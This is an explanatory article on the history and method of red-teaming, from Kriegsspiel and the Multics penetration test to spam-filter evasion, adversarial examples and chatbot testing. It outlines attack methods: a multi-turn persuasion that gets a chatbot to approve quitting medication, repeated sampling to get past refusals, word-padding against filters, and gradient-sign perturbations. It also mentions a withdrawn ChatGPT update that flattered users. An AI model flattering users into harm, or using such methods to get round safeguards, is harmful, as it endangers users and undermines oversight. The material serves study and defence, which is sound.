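# Red-teaming of AI behaviour: from computer security to companionship and advice

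## What red-teaming means and where the word comes from

Red-teaming is the practice of testing a system by looking for ways to make it fail, usually by playing the part of an adversary or a difficult user. Armed forces use it on war plans, security firms on computer networks, and AI companies on chatbots before releasing them. The testers are called the red team, and in military and security usage the people who own or defend the system are called the blue team.

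A chatbot's maker might rule that it must never encourage anyone to stop taking prescribed medicine. A tester asks it directly whether to stop taking antidepressants, and the chatbot recommends talking to the doctor. The tester then poses as a woman who has felt well for months. She says that the pills make her tired, that her sister stopped hers without trouble, and that the doctor has no appointments until next month. After ten friendly messages, she says she has thrown the pills away and wants to hear that she did the right thing. If the chatbot congratulates her, the tester has found a flaw, which means a capability or behaviour that breaks the maker's policy. The tester saves the conversation and passes it to the people who can change the chatbot.

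*AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) defines red-teaming as methodically probing a system as an adversary would, and adds that with chatbots the "adversary" may be someone who sets off a bad reply by accident. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) starts from a working definition of red-teaming as structured testing to identify flaws and vulnerabilities in AI systems, then argues that the practice should be much broader.

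Red-teaming differs from benchmarking, though people often confuse the two. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a fixed way of scoring the answers. The developer of the medicine chatbot might put the same 500 questions, word for word, to every new version to compare versions. The tester instead chose each message after reading the last reply. This let the tester find a failure for which nobody had written a question, but it also makes the result hard to compare with anyone else's.

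An audit is a check against a standard. An auditor of the same company would check whether it has a written rule about medicines, whether it keeps records of complaints, and whether anybody reads them. The company could pass all these checks even if its chatbot fails.

The practice closest to red-teaming is the penetration test, an authorised attempt to break into a computer system to find its weaknesses. A penetration tester would attack the chatbot's servers, perhaps by trying to read other people's conversations, but the chatbot congratulated the woman on throwing away her pills without any break-in.

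In practice these overlap. A developer can turn successful attacks into a benchmark. A government can build an audit on red-teaming, as President Biden did in October 2023 with an executive order that required developers of the riskiest models to share their red-team results (President Trump rescinded it in January 2025). Gillespie and colleagues consider the boundary between red-teaming and other kinds of evaluation, including penetration testing, still unsettled. The Defense Science Board drew probably the most useful dividing line in *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities* (2003), a review for the Pentagon. It said that deliberate challenge separates red teams from other management tools, but conceded that the boundary is not sharp.

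### Military origins

Histories of red-teaming usually start with Kriegsspiel (German for "war game"), a Prussian game in which two teams of officers commanded imaginary forces on a map and an umpire worked out what happened when they met. Majumdar and colleagues write that the Prussian army adopted it in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red for the enemy, and they trace the "red" in "red team" to those pieces. Henning (2021), in *"Game on!" A research project on the Prussian Kriegsspiel*, dates its introduction to 1824, which is also the date of the oldest of the 18 rulesets she collected. The two dates probably refer to different versions. Georg Leopold von Reisswitz presented an expensive version to the king in 1812. His son reworked it for ordinary topographic maps, and the king ordered sets of the new version for his regiments in 1824.

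Other writers trace the colour to the Cold War. Gillespie and colleagues credit the US military with coining the term for exercises in which some of its own people played the enemy, then the Soviet Union. The RAND Corporation, a think tank, ran simulations of this kind for the US government, and Rosenberg's *Being "Red"* discusses the difficulty of playing the Soviet side in games at the Naval War College. In a discussion published by the Council on Foreign Relations, Micah Zenko, who has written a book on red teams, said the earliest public use he had found was from 1963, when a columnist described a red team in the Pentagon that Defense Secretary Robert McNamara called his devil's advocates. The team was considering the purchase of a bomber, and its members started from an end result and worked backwards to how they had reached it.

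Zenko describes that team as scrutinising a purchase, which is quite different from playing a Soviet general. American planners also didn't always use red for Moscow. In their colour-coded war plans of the early twentieth century, red was Great Britain, and the title of Friedman's *Blue versus purple* (2016), a history of the Naval War College and the Soviet Union, suggests that the college once used purple for the Soviet side. The Cold War explanation still looks better than the Prussian one, because the first known use in print is American and from the 1960s.

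Some accounts trace red-teaming further back, to the devil's advocate, the Catholic official who argued against candidates for sainthood. They date the office differently. *Friendly Fire* (2015), the Foreign Policy Research Institute's review of Zenko's *Red Team* (2015), places it in the thirteenth century, while the publisher's page for the book gives the eleventh. The office is a precedent for the method but doesn't explain where the word comes from.

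After the attacks of 11 September 2001, George Tenet, the director of central intelligence, ordered a "red cell" to produce contrarian analysis. According to the CIA, its memos were meant to provoke thought, not to be authoritative. Clement, in an article on the CIA's website, dates the cell to the day after the attacks. The US Army later taught red-teaming to officers at Fort Leavenworth. Several of the Pentagon's formal red teams predate the attacks, although Majumdar and colleagues present such teams as a response to 2001. The Defense Science Board describes a Navy programme from the early 1970s that looked for ways the Soviet Union might threaten American missile submarines, an Army organisation from 1999, and a Pentagon team from June 2001. American intelligence officials had also tried to set up a formal devil's advocate after the Arab-Israeli war of October 1973. According to *Instituting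 Devils Advocacy in IC Analysis after October 1973 War*, that attempt produced neither an office nor a procedure, but its lessons helped bring about the Red Cell.

### What a language model does

A chatbot runs on a language model, a program that is trained on text and responds to text with more text. It works in tokens, each a word or a piece of one. Given all the text so far, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities. The software draws one token based on these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats until the reply is complete.

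To train a language model, a developer first has it predict each next token in an enormous body of text, adjusting its billions of internal numbers slightly towards the right answer each time. At this stage the model continues text fluently but has no particular tendency to help, so it may follow a question with five more questions. The developer then trains it on example requests paired with good replies. Next, people compare alternative replies to the same request and mark the better one, and the developer uses their choices to push the model towards replies they prefer. This last step is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. In some versions, another model compares the replies using written principles.

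Refusals come from the same process. The training examples include requests that the model should decline, along with innocent ones that resemble them. Refusal is therefore a learned tendency, which may be strong for wordings close to the examples and weak for wordings, languages or moods they did not cover. Developers often add other safeguards, such as standing instructions that the user does not see, or a classifier (a program that sorts inputs into classes) that blocks certain messages.

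Replies vary because the software draws tokens at random. With a score z for each token, the probability of token i is

p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T)

where the sum runs over all tokens j and T, the "temperature", is a setting that the developer chooses. Suppose the choice is between one token that opens a refusal and one that opens a compliant answer, and the first scores 2 points higher. At T = 1 the refusal begins 88% of the time. At T = 0.5 the figure is 98%, and at T = 2 it is 73%. Much then hangs on that one draw, since every later token depends on the text before it.

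If a chatbot gives a harmful reply to a message with probability p, the chance of at least one harmful reply in n independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 1% and a hundred attempts, this is 63%, so a tester learns little from a single refusal. Testers commonly report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce a response judged harmful. The same chatbot could score 1% if each attempt counts separately, or 63% if a message counts as successful when any of a hundred attempts works.

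### The five parts of an exercise

Any red-teaming exercise has a system under test, an imagined person who causes the failure, a search for failures, a judge, and some use of the findings. The Defense Science Board's chairman called the Pentagon's record with red teams "mixed at best" in a covering memo to the 2003 review. The Board's cases are a good guide to where red-teaming goes wrong.

The system may be the bare language model or the finished chatbot, with its hidden instructions, filters and perhaps a memory of earlier conversations. Results for one may not hold for the other. Majumdar and colleagues argue that most AI testing covers only the model and misses failures that arise from how the product, its users and their surroundings interact.

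Security specialists describe the imagined person in a threat model, a statement of who might cause harm, what they want, what they know and what they can do. In the medicine example, that person is a tired patient with no ill will and no technical knowledge. A tester who had pictured a hacker would have typed different messages. The Defense Science Board warned of red teams that fail to capture an adversary's culture and instead mirror their own. One missile-defence programme chose about half a dozen young officers and civil servants with recent engineering degrees, partly because they had no special knowledge of countermeasures and no classified information. They designed ways to defeat American defences with commercial electronics and standard machine tools, and some of their devices went on to flight tests.

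Someone has to produce the attempts in the search, by typing them, running a script or using another language model. The number of attempts matters, for the reason just given, and so does freedom to try things. The US military described its exercise Millennium Challenge 2002 as an experiment in which the opposing force would have some free play. The officer who commanded that force raised concerns about how the exercise went, and the Board judged that it was more a demonstration than an experiment.

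Then a judge, who may be the tester, a panel or a language model with written instructions, decides whether a reply counts as a failure. A penetration tester can usually tell whether an attack worked, for example by checking whether a file opened, but two careful people could disagree about whether "it sounds like you made the choice that felt right" encourages someone to give up her medicine. Gillespie and colleagues point out that AI companies rarely explain how they decide what counts as harmful, so it is unclear whose values the judge applies. Henning counts a similar reliance on umpires among the main limitations of Kriegsspiel.

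Majumdar and colleagues want organisations to track the findings, rank them by risk, fix what needs fixing and check that the fixes cause no new problems. They argue that without these steps the exercise is only for show. The young engineers' devices flew, but the Defense Science Board could not tell whether the missile-defence programme had changed much as a result. The Navy's red-team programme for submarines, by contrast, was still running after some three decades. One reason the Board gave was that the red team answered to a senior official outside the submarine programme's management, who had the power to act on its findings.

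### Timeline

- 1967: A US computer conference holds a session on security and privacy in shared computers.
- 1974: US Air Force testers report on their break-ins to the Multics operating system.
- 1995: Dan Farmer and Wietse Venema release SATAN, a network-scanning program.
- 2001: The CIA sets up its Red Cell.
- 2003: The Defense Science Board reviews red-teaming at the Pentagon.
- 2004: Dalvi and colleagues publish *Adversarial Classification*.
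- 2013: Szegedy and colleagues describe adversarial examples for image classifiers.
- 2019: Facebook researchers pay crowdworkers to slip offensive messages past a classifier.
- February 2022: DeepMind researchers use one language model to attack another.
- August 2022: Anthropic publishes a collection of crowdworkers' attacks on its models.
- November 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- March 2023: OpenAI releases GPT-4 after tests by more than 50 outside experts.
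- August 2023: More than 2,000 people attack chatbots at the DEF CON hacking conference.
- October 2023: President Biden signs an executive order on AI that covers red-teaming.
- January 2025: President Trump rescinds the order.
- April 2025: OpenAI withdraws a ChatGPT update that flattered users.
- January 2026: California's law on companion chatbots takes effect.

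## Breaking into computers to test them, 1967 to the 1990s

Until the mid-1960s most computers ran one job at a time. An operator with a secret job could clear the room, run it, and wipe the machine before loading the next one. This no longer worked with time-sharing, in which a computer switches between users so fast that each seems to have it to themselves. The computer holds several people's programs and data in memory at once, and only the operating system, the program that controls all the others, keeps them apart.

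The US Air Force wanted shared computers because they cost less than many separate ones and let people share data. But its users held different security clearances, and some held none. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, explained why the usual protections would fail. Manufacturers had built their operating systems to survive faulty programs, and had dismissed the idea that a user might attack one on purpose. For example, many systems cut off anyone who typed a wrong password three times. But on several of them, a user who sent an interrupt signal while the error message was printing got another try that did not count toward the limit. A program could therefore try passwords as fast as the line allowed.

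The Air Force mostly coped by clearing every user for the most secret file on the machine, or by keeping separate machines for separate work. Anderson thought secure shared machines might cut the cost of running the Air Force's classified computing by 20 to 40%.

The Pentagon convened a task force on computer security in October 1967. Its report, the Defense Science Board's *Security Controls for Computer Systems* (1970), is usually called the Ware report after its editor, Willis Ware of RAND. Everything in it could be found in a good technical library, but the Board controlled its circulation because readers would take it for official policy. The task force was supposed to recommend a research programme. According to Anderson, its members discovered that nobody understood the problem well enough, so they produced definitions and a long account of the problem's scope instead. He called the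 report a milestone but thought it might have done harm, because it listed conditions that a secure computer must meet without establishing that they were enough.

By then, groups of penetration testers called "tiger teams" were already at work, and every one that Anderson knew of had succeeded. He still doubted their value because the results depended heavily on who was in the team.

### The Multics test

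Multics, sold by Honeywell, was probably the hardest system on the market to break into. Its designers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and elsewhere had made security a main goal from 1965. The Air Force hoped to put Secret and Top Secret users on one Multics machine at its Pentagon data centre. Karger and Schell recalled in *Thirty Years Later* (2002) that the Air Force first proposed a joint project to strengthen the system, but Honeywell declined because it considered Multics secure enough. The Air Force then set out to gather evidence about the system's security.

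Roger Schell, the major who had managed Anderson's study, did the work with Paul Karger, a second lieutenant. Both had helped develop Multics at MIT and wanted to show that it needed improvement, so they were not neutral. Their bias matters less than it would in an opinion survey, because other people could check whether each break-in worked.

Multics divided its programs and data into segments. Each time a program tried to access a segment, the hardware was supposed to check whether the user had permission to read, write or run it. The system also ranked programs in eight "rings", with the core of the operating system in ring 0 and ordinary users' programs further out.

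Karger and Schell (1974), in *Multics Security Evaluation*, reported a deliberately small effort that took less than half of one person's time. They aimed to find one weakness each in the hardware, the software, and the procedures for running the system. For each, they guessed where a weakness might be and checked whether it existed. They then tried out an attack on the Multics machine at the Rome Air Development Center, an Air Force laboratory, before using the working version on the machine at MIT. They also tried to work as a real spy would, taking or changing sensitive data without the staff noticing. Rehearsing at Rome helped because mistakes there left no traces at MIT.

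To test the hardware, Karger and Schell wrote a program called the subverter. It ran for 1,100 operating hours, and about once a minute it tried something the machine should forbid, such as writing to a segment without permission. While experimenting with it, they came across a sequence of instructions that made the processor skip its permission check. An instruction in one segment told the processor to run an instruction at the start of a second segment, which then followed a pointer in the first segment to reach a third. If this was laid out exactly right, the processor ignored the permissions on the third segment. Honeywell indicated informally that its engineers had introduced the error in a modification at MIT and then copied it to every other site.

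The testers looked for one software weakness and found three. To exploit one of them, a user's program called a ring 0 program that would store a result at an address the user supplied. Ring 0 programs can write almost anywhere, so a checking routine first followed the address to make sure that the user could write there too. But the user could supply an address that advanced by one step each time a program followed it, so that the ring 0 program wrote to a forbidden location after the routine had checked a permitted one. MIT had independently fixed this flaw in February 1973, but the attack worked on the Rome machine, which had not yet received the change.

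Another flaw came from a change made to save time. The processor had a "master mode" in which it carried out any instruction without checking permissions. The original design allowed this mode only in ring 0, but the designers later let one master-mode program, which reported errors such as division by zero, run in the user's own ring. A user could make that program continue in master mode at a location the user chose. The first attempt, in June 1972, crashed the machine because the testers had worked from an out-of-date listing of the program, and the maintenance staff attributed the crash to a disk error.

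The testers also gained access to the password file, changed the identity the system had recorded for a user, and altered the dates when files were last modified. Their most ambitious attack targeted Honeywell's software distribution. They planted a trap door, a hidden way past the controls, in the development version of Multics at MIT, and Honeywell then shipped it to the Pentagon. Karger and Schell had made it harmless, so an attacker would have had to change one more instruction to use it. Nobody found it until about a year after they published, when an odd error message turned up during a security audit at General Motors. They also write that they left no trap doors behind after the analysis, which is hard to reconcile with this account unless they did not count harmless ones.

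They were otherwise careful. They bought computer time under contracts that allowed security testing, used no privileged accounts on the machines they attacked, kept their notes in a safe approved for Top Secret papers, and did not publish until Honeywell and MIT had fixed the security holes.

Karger and Schell concluded that Multics was not secure enough to serve as an open system with users of every clearance. They also judged its design much better than its competitors', good enough for Secret and Top Secret users in a benign setting, and a sound base for a more secure system. The Air Force got its improvements, and in 1985 the strengthened Multics earned a B2, one of the higher government security ratings. A more thorough redesign stopped in 1976 when the Air Force ended its computer security work.

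### From hunches to a method

Karger and Schell acknowledged that their search was not systematic. Clark Weissman, who had served on Anderson's panel, published a more orderly procedure, the Flaw Hypothesis Methodology, in 1973. Weissman (1995) set it out for the US Navy in *Handbook for the Computer Security Certification of Trusted Systems*. The method has four stages: generating possible flaws, confirming them, generalising from them and eliminating them.

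Suppose a university in the 1970s has one time-sharing computer for both its students and its examinations office. The university's rules forbid students from reading examination papers in advance. It hires a team to test the computer.

To generate hypotheses, the team first reads the manuals and the program code and writes down every way it can imagine a student getting hold of a paper. Weissman lists ten places to look, including past experience with other systems, unclear parts of the design, odd behaviour, and the habits of the operators. One tester has seen other computers leave deleted files readable on the disk, and suggests that this one might too. Another notices that the office prints its papers on a shared printer, and wonders whether the computer makes a temporary copy that students can open. A third suspects that the operators use an obvious password.

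The team first decides which hypotheses deserve the effort, then checks those on paper, and only then tries them on the machine. Weissman says that most tests never get beyond pencil and paper. Here the team sees from the code that the computer overwrites deleted files, and drops its first hypothesis. The printing program looks worse, because it puts a copy of each document in an area that every user can read. The team makes up a dummy examination paper, prints it from the office's account, logs in as a student and opens the copy. This confirms the flaw, and the team leaves the password for later.

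The next stage is to generalise. The printing program may not be the only one that makes copies, so the team looks for others and finds that the backup program and the text editor also make them. All three create new files with the machine's standard setting, which lets anyone read them. The printing flaw is one case of a wider mistake, which the team might have missed if it had stopped at the first flaw.

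Elimination means removing the flaw and checking the repair. The team recommends that every copy take on the permissions of the original, because if the university changed only the printing program, students would still find papers in the backup area. After the change, the team repeats the attack through all three programs and checks that the examinations office can still print.

How well the method works depends on the people using it. Weissman wanted experienced testers, people who knew the target system, and "creative folks with bizarre ideas" about how its parts might interact. He also wanted the manufacturer's staff on the team, even though the manufacturer, unlike the testers, hopes that no flaws will be found.

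### What counts as a flaw

Without the university's rule about examination papers, the team in that example would have discovered only that students can read copies of other people's documents, which might be a convenience. Weissman defines a flaw as a capability that the designers did not specify and that someone can exploit to breach security. He writes that the written security policy "defines success", since it determines whether a breach has occurred.

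Defining a breach by the system's policy spares testers many arguments. On Multics, a user without permission to write to a segment either managed to write to it or didn't. The definition also makes the result depend on the quality of the policy. If a university forgot to forbid students from reading the marks, a team that checked only against the rules would pass a machine that showed them to everyone. Weissman therefore included the policy itself among the things a tester should check for flaws. Later testers adopted the definition, including people testing products such as companion chatbots, where nobody may have written down what a breach would be.

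### What a clean result is worth

Anderson wrote that when a tiger team fails to break in, all anyone can say is that the security of the system is unknown. By his reasoning, the examinations office should not have relaxed if the university's team had found nothing. Karger and Schell made the same point two years later, writing that a team can show that vulnerabilities exist but cannot prove that there are none.

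An ordinary software test works through a specification, checking that each function works as described, and ends when every function has been checked. Security testers look for things a system does without its designers' knowledge, and nobody has a list of those. They stop when they run out of time, money or ideas, and any flaw they did not think of is still there. The problem is worse with chatbots because their replies vary randomly.

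Trap doors are an extreme case, because a competent attacker builds one that opens only to a secret password. A tester could use the system for years without typing it by accident. Karger and Schell called quality checks and authorised hacking "utterly useless" for finding such malicious software. But Karger was by then working in a group of authorised hackers at IBM, and he thought such work useful for finding other weaknesses.

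Weissman agreed that testing cannot show that a system is flawless, but he gave a clean result more weight than Anderson did. He thought it put a reasonable bound on the knowledge and experience an attacker would need. If skilled people with the source code spend months on a system and fail, an amateur will probably fail too. This seems right, and many owners want to know little more. But it offers little assurance against a foreign intelligence service, and it depends on the testers' skill, which the owner may be unable to judge.

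From 1983, the Pentagon's security criteria nonetheless required a system seeking any of the three highest ratings to undergo a penetration test in which the testers found no flaws. The rule is defensible because the manufacturer had already had to produce a good deal of other evidence about the system. Without that evidence, the rule would have rewarded manufacturers for facing a poor team.

### Hack and patch

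The cheaper approach was to let people attack a system and then repair the flaws they found. Weissman called this "hack and patch" and considered it a losing strategy, because the manufacturer has to fix every flaw to stop an attacker who needs only one.

Anderson gives the example of a Honeywell computer whose operators knew that users could do damage if they wrote programs freely. The operators took away the most powerful programming language and left users a version of FORTRAN, a language for scientific calculation, that could not handle files or call other routines. This greatly limited honest users, but attackers still found a way in. They wrote machine instructions as ordinary numbers in a table, then used a neglected FORTRAN command to make the computer jump into the table and carry them out. Once they could run their own instructions, they asked the system for files belonging to users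 called 0, 1, 2 and so on. To establish that no such users existed, the computer had to copy parts of its master list, which contained names and passwords, into memory that the attackers could read, and it did not clear them afterwards.

Anderson's answer was to design security in from the start. His panel proposed a "reference monitor", a part of the system that every request for data must pass through. Karger and Schell give three conditions for it: nobody can tamper with it, nothing can go around it, and it must be small enough for someone to prove that it works correctly. Existing operating systems were far too large and tangled for such a proof. Patching could not change that, because it left the design as it was.

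The Multics results are a good argument for funding testing as well as design and mathematical proof. Engineers introduced the faulty permission check, which was not in the design, when they modified machines already in use. The master-mode hole came from two features that looked harmless separately. Proving the original design correct would have revealed neither flaw. For this reason, Weissman argued that testing should accompany secure design. Designers and reviewers gather evidence that the plans follow the policy and the code follows the plans, and testers look for places where this fails, including areas that proofs rarely cover, such as documentation and daily operation.

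Timing is the main practical difficulty. Testers need a finished system, but a serious flaw found that late may force the manufacturer to redo the specifications, the code and the evidence for both. Weissman describes an unresolved dispute over who should pay. The government held that manufacturers had promised to deliver security, while manufacturers objected that they could not price a test with no fixed end. He preferred building a series of prototypes, so that flaws in one could inform the design of the next.

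### Testing the staff as well

During the 1990s more and more military computers joined networks, and the tools for attacking them became easy to get. From 1995 anyone could use the free program SATAN to search networked machines for well-known weaknesses, so an attacker no longer needed to know a particular processor as Karger and Schell had.

In June 1997 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff ran an exercise called Eligible Receiver to find out how vulnerable the armed forces were to attacks on their computers. A red team from the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones, played hackers working for a hostile state. The team could use only publicly available equipment and software, not the agency's secret tools. Most people on the other side did not know an exercise was under way. Within days the team had broken into computers at the Pentagon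 and at the Pacific Command in Hawaii, and could read, forge and block messages. It only simulated its attacks on civilian targets such as the power grid.

Karger and Schell had tested whether the Multics operating system had security holes. In Eligible Receiver, the NSA team tested more broadly whether a military command could still function once an enemy was inside its computers, so the officers reading the messages were part of the system under test. In this respect, the exercise was closer to the older military red team than to a penetration test.

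Members of the NSA team reportedly also telephoned offices, claimed to be technical staff and asked for passwords, which some people gave them. Security specialists call this social engineering. Anderson had warned in 1972 of a version in which an attacker sends the operators a useful program with a trap door inside, or a forged update that looks as if it came from the manufacturer. By the 1990s Weissman included human actions and operating procedures in the system that testers should examine, and security firms later offered deceptive phone calls and e-mails as a regular part of their tests.

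A policy can cover people as easily as files, for instance by forbidding staff to give out passwords over the phone. But a clerk who refuses a brusque caller may help a friendly one, or give way at the end of a long shift, so a tester can't infer much from one refusal about the next call. The test also deceives staff who haven't agreed to it, even though their employer has. Karger and Schell never had this problem when testing a processor. A careful team therefore settles beforehand which lies it may tell and whether managers will learn who fell for them.

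## Attacks on machine-learning classifiers

Programmers had written every rule that Multics enforced. By the early 2000s, many mailboxes had spam filters that used machine learning. Developers gave such a filter thousands of messages that people had marked as spam or legitimate, and it learned from the words how to tell them apart. A spammer can get past this kind of filter without finding any mistake in its code, by sending a message that resembles legitimate mail in whatever respects the filter measures.

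A common type of filter, naive Bayes, gives each message a score. In simplified form:

score = ln(P(spam)/P(legitimate)) + Σ ln(P(word | spam)/P(word | legitimate))

The first term reflects how common spam is overall, and the sum runs over the words in the message. P(word | spam) is the share of the spam examples that contain the word. A word that appears equally often in spam and legitimate mail adds nothing to the score, and a word 2.2 times as common in legitimate mail subtracts about 0.8. The filter blocks any message whose score reaches a threshold. Owners are wary of setting the threshold too low, because losing a real message is much worse than deleting an advertisement.

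Suppose a spam filter blocks messages that score 1.0 or more, and a spammer's advertisement scores 3.5. The spammer adds harmless words such as "agenda" at the bottom, and each one lowers the score by 0.8. Three words lower it to 1.1, which is still too high. A fourth lowers it to 0.3, and the filter lets the message through.

### Spam as a game

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) treats spam filtering as a game in which the spammer and the filter both have costs and rewards. The spammer's best move is the lowest-cost set of changes that gets the message through, provided the cost is less than the value of delivery. In the paper's experiments, delivery was worth 20 units and each added word cost 1, so the spammer could add about 20 words before the cost outweighed the reward.

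Lowering the threshold to 0.3 would stop the advertisement, but also a good deal of legitimate mail. The filter's best response instead uses the fact that a spammer who adds as few words as possible stops as soon as the message gets through. A disguised message therefore sits just under the threshold, and removing any one of the added words would push it back over (here, from 0.3 to 1.1). For each message that would pass, the new filter finds which spam messages such a spammer would have turned into that message, and adds up their probabilities. It then weighs the total against the probability that the message is legitimate.

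Dalvi and colleagues tested this on 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. The ordinary filter missed 94 of the unaltered spam messages, and all 481 after the simulated spammer added words. The new filter missed 93 of the altered messages and blocked no legitimate mail. When the spammer replaced words with synonyms instead, the ordinary filter missed 408 and the new one missed 164.

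These figures make the new filter look better than it is, because its designers gave it the spammer's exact costs and the spammer did not know that it existed. In the example above, a spammer who knew about the filter could add a fifth word so that the message's score was no longer suspiciously close to the threshold. When Dalvi and colleagues ran the word-adding game for more rounds, it never reached a stable outcome. The spammer kept adding the same few innocent words until the retrained filter stopped counting them as innocent. The spammer then stopped using them, and after the next retraining the filter counted them as innocent again.

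Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, called it unrealistic to assume, as earlier work had, that the spammer has a complete copy of the filter. Their spammer has only an e-mail account behind the filter, and can send messages to it and see which ones arrive. The spammer starts with an altered spam message that gets through, then undoes changes one at a time or replaces two changes with one, keeping each new version that still gets through. Lowd and Meek proved that for filters of this type the search ends with at most twice the smallest possible number of changes.

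Lowd and Meek tried the search on filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. With a list of 1,000 common English words, the median disguise against naive Bayes involved 34 changes and took about 25,000 test messages to find. With a dictionary of 23,000 words, the disguise needed only 23 changes, but finding it took 261,000 test messages. In 16% of the runs against naive Bayes, the search could not start because the spammer could not find a single word that made a difference. An e-mail provider might well notice 25,000 messages to one account, but Lowd and Meek had chosen their method because it was easy to analyse, and they thought someone who knew about spam could use far fewer.

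### Kinds of attack

Many filters keep learning from new mail, so a spammer can also interfere with their training. In *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006) call an attack causative if it alters the training data, and exploratory if it acts only on the trained classifier. They also place attacks on a spectrum from targeted, where the attacker cares about one or a few particular messages, to indiscriminate, where almost any message will do.

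They also separate attacks on integrity, which get something harmful past the classifier, from attacks on availability, which cause so many errors that the classifier becomes useless. Adding the four words is an exploratory attack on integrity. In a causative attack on availability, a spammer might send thousands of messages full of ordinary words. The filter learns to treat these words as signs of spam and blocks real mail, and the owner eventually switches it off.

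The vocabulary has since changed. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its current taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), in March 2025. It uses "poisoning" for attacks on training and "evasion" for attacks that alter the input to a finished classifier. It adds attacks on privacy, which extract information about the training data or the model.

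They also sort attackers by what they know. A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including its parameters. A black-box attacker can do little more than submit inputs and see the results, and grey-box attackers fall in between. Dalvi's spammer had white-box knowledge, while Lowd and Meek's was close to black-box. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, a history of the field, point out that even a black-box attacker knows what the classifier is for, and so knows roughly what data its developers used and which changes to an input might affect the result.

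### Adversarial examples

Naive Bayes adds up one number per word, which makes it a linear classifier. Some researchers hoped that nonlinear classifiers, which use more complicated arithmetic, would be harder to evade. In 2013 Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov attacked a nonlinear detector of malicious PDF files, and their most aggressive method worked on only 0.025% of the files. They attributed the low success rate to the detector's design. Biggio and Roli explain that the attack suited linear classifiers and was too simple for this detector.

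Biggio and other colleagues then used the gradient, which shows how fast a classifier's score changes as each part of the input changes. By changing inputs in the direction that lowered the score, they also evaded nonlinear classifiers. Šrndić and Laskov later used the same method to evade the kind of PDF detector they had thought robust. As Anderson had warned about tiger teams, the earlier failed attack had not shown whether the detector was secure.

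Researchers at Google, New York University and elsewhere also came to use the gradient, but with a different aim. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) studied neural networks, which are classifiers that pass an input through many layers of simple calculations. According to Biggio and Roli, they wanted to understand what such networks pick up from a picture, so they looked for the smallest change that would produce a wrong label. They expected to see changes to the background or to the shape of the object, but the changes they found were almost invisible.

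Szegedy and colleagues called these altered pictures adversarial examples. They also found that a change made for one network could cause the same error in another network trained on different pictures. An attacker can therefore train a substitute network, develop an attack on it, and use that attack against a system whose internals are secret.

Many later papers date the field from this discovery. Biggio and Roli object that the field began in 2004 with work on spam, and that neural-network researchers later rediscovered much that security researchers already knew. Biggio has a stake in this, because the neglected work included his own gradient attack. But Vassilev and colleagues also credit both groups with finding the method independently in 2013. They trace early evasion attacks to the 2004 work on spam and, before that, to work by Michael Kearns and Ming Li in 1988.

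Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Szegedy soon published a much quicker method in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). It needs only one gradient calculation:

η = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here x is the picture as a list of pixel values, y is its correct label, and θ is the network's weights, the numbers learned in training. J measures the network's error. The gradient ∇ₓJ lists, for each pixel, how fast the error would rise if that pixel became slightly brighter, and the sign function keeps only the direction, up or down. The attacker brightens or darkens each pixel by ε, whichever raises the error. The pattern of changes is η, and the altered picture is x + η.

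Goodfellow and colleagues explained why this works with an argument from linearity. Take a classifier that multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results, so that its score is w·x. Adding η shifts the score by w·η. If every pixel moves by ε in whichever direction its weight favours, the shift is

ε × n × m

where n is the number of pixels and m the average size of a weight, ignoring its sign. With 10,000 pixels, each changed by 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, and an average weight of 0.1, the score shifts by 10. Changes of the same size in random directions would mostly cancel out, and if all the weights were about equal in size the typical shift would be only 0.1. It's the spammer's trick again, with 10,000 words that subtract 0.001 each. A larger picture makes the attack easier, because the shift grows with the number of pixels while each change stays as small as before.

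Goodfellow and colleagues suggested that neural networks, though not linear, are close enough to linear to be fooled in the same way. One of their networks misclassified 89.4% of the altered pictures, with an average confidence of 97.6%. The 2018 survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* gives an error rate of about 63 to 69% for the method on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The rate stayed in that range as ε, the size of the change to each pixel, rose from 2 to 32 on a scale of 0 to 255, so larger changes helped the attacker little.

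The success of such a crude method was part of Goodfellow's evidence for the linear explanation. Later experiments in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) count against it. The networks in these experiments divide the space of possible pictures into regions and are exactly linear within each one. A picture and its altered version fell in different regions, although under the linear explanation they should fall in the same one. The network was also less linear along the path between them than in a random direction.

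*Towards Explaining Adversarial Examples Phenomenon in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) compares the main theories, including a rival account in which networks rely on features that really do predict the label but that small changes can wipe out. An attacker doesn't need to know which theory is right, but this one seems more promising. It would also help to explain why one alteration works on several networks, since they may all have learned the same fragile features.

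### Defences

Goodfellow and colleagues also proposed a defence, adversarial training, in which developers generate adversarial examples during training and feed them back to the model with the correct labels. Many other researchers proposed defences, most of which failed.

Several defences worked by hiding the gradient, so that an attacker could not tell which way to change each pixel. This stops the gradient-sign method but does not correct the classifier's mistakes. An attacker can train a substitute with a usable gradient, create adversarial examples on it, and use them against the original classifier. One such defence, distillation, failed this way. Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner bypassed 10 methods for detecting adversarial examples, and Florian Tramèr and colleagues bypassed 13 further defences. Vassilev and colleagues say the field has a history of testing defences against weak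 attackers, and that stronger attackers then break them. Tramèr's group wanted each new defence to be tested against an adaptive attack, which is an attack designed for that particular defence.

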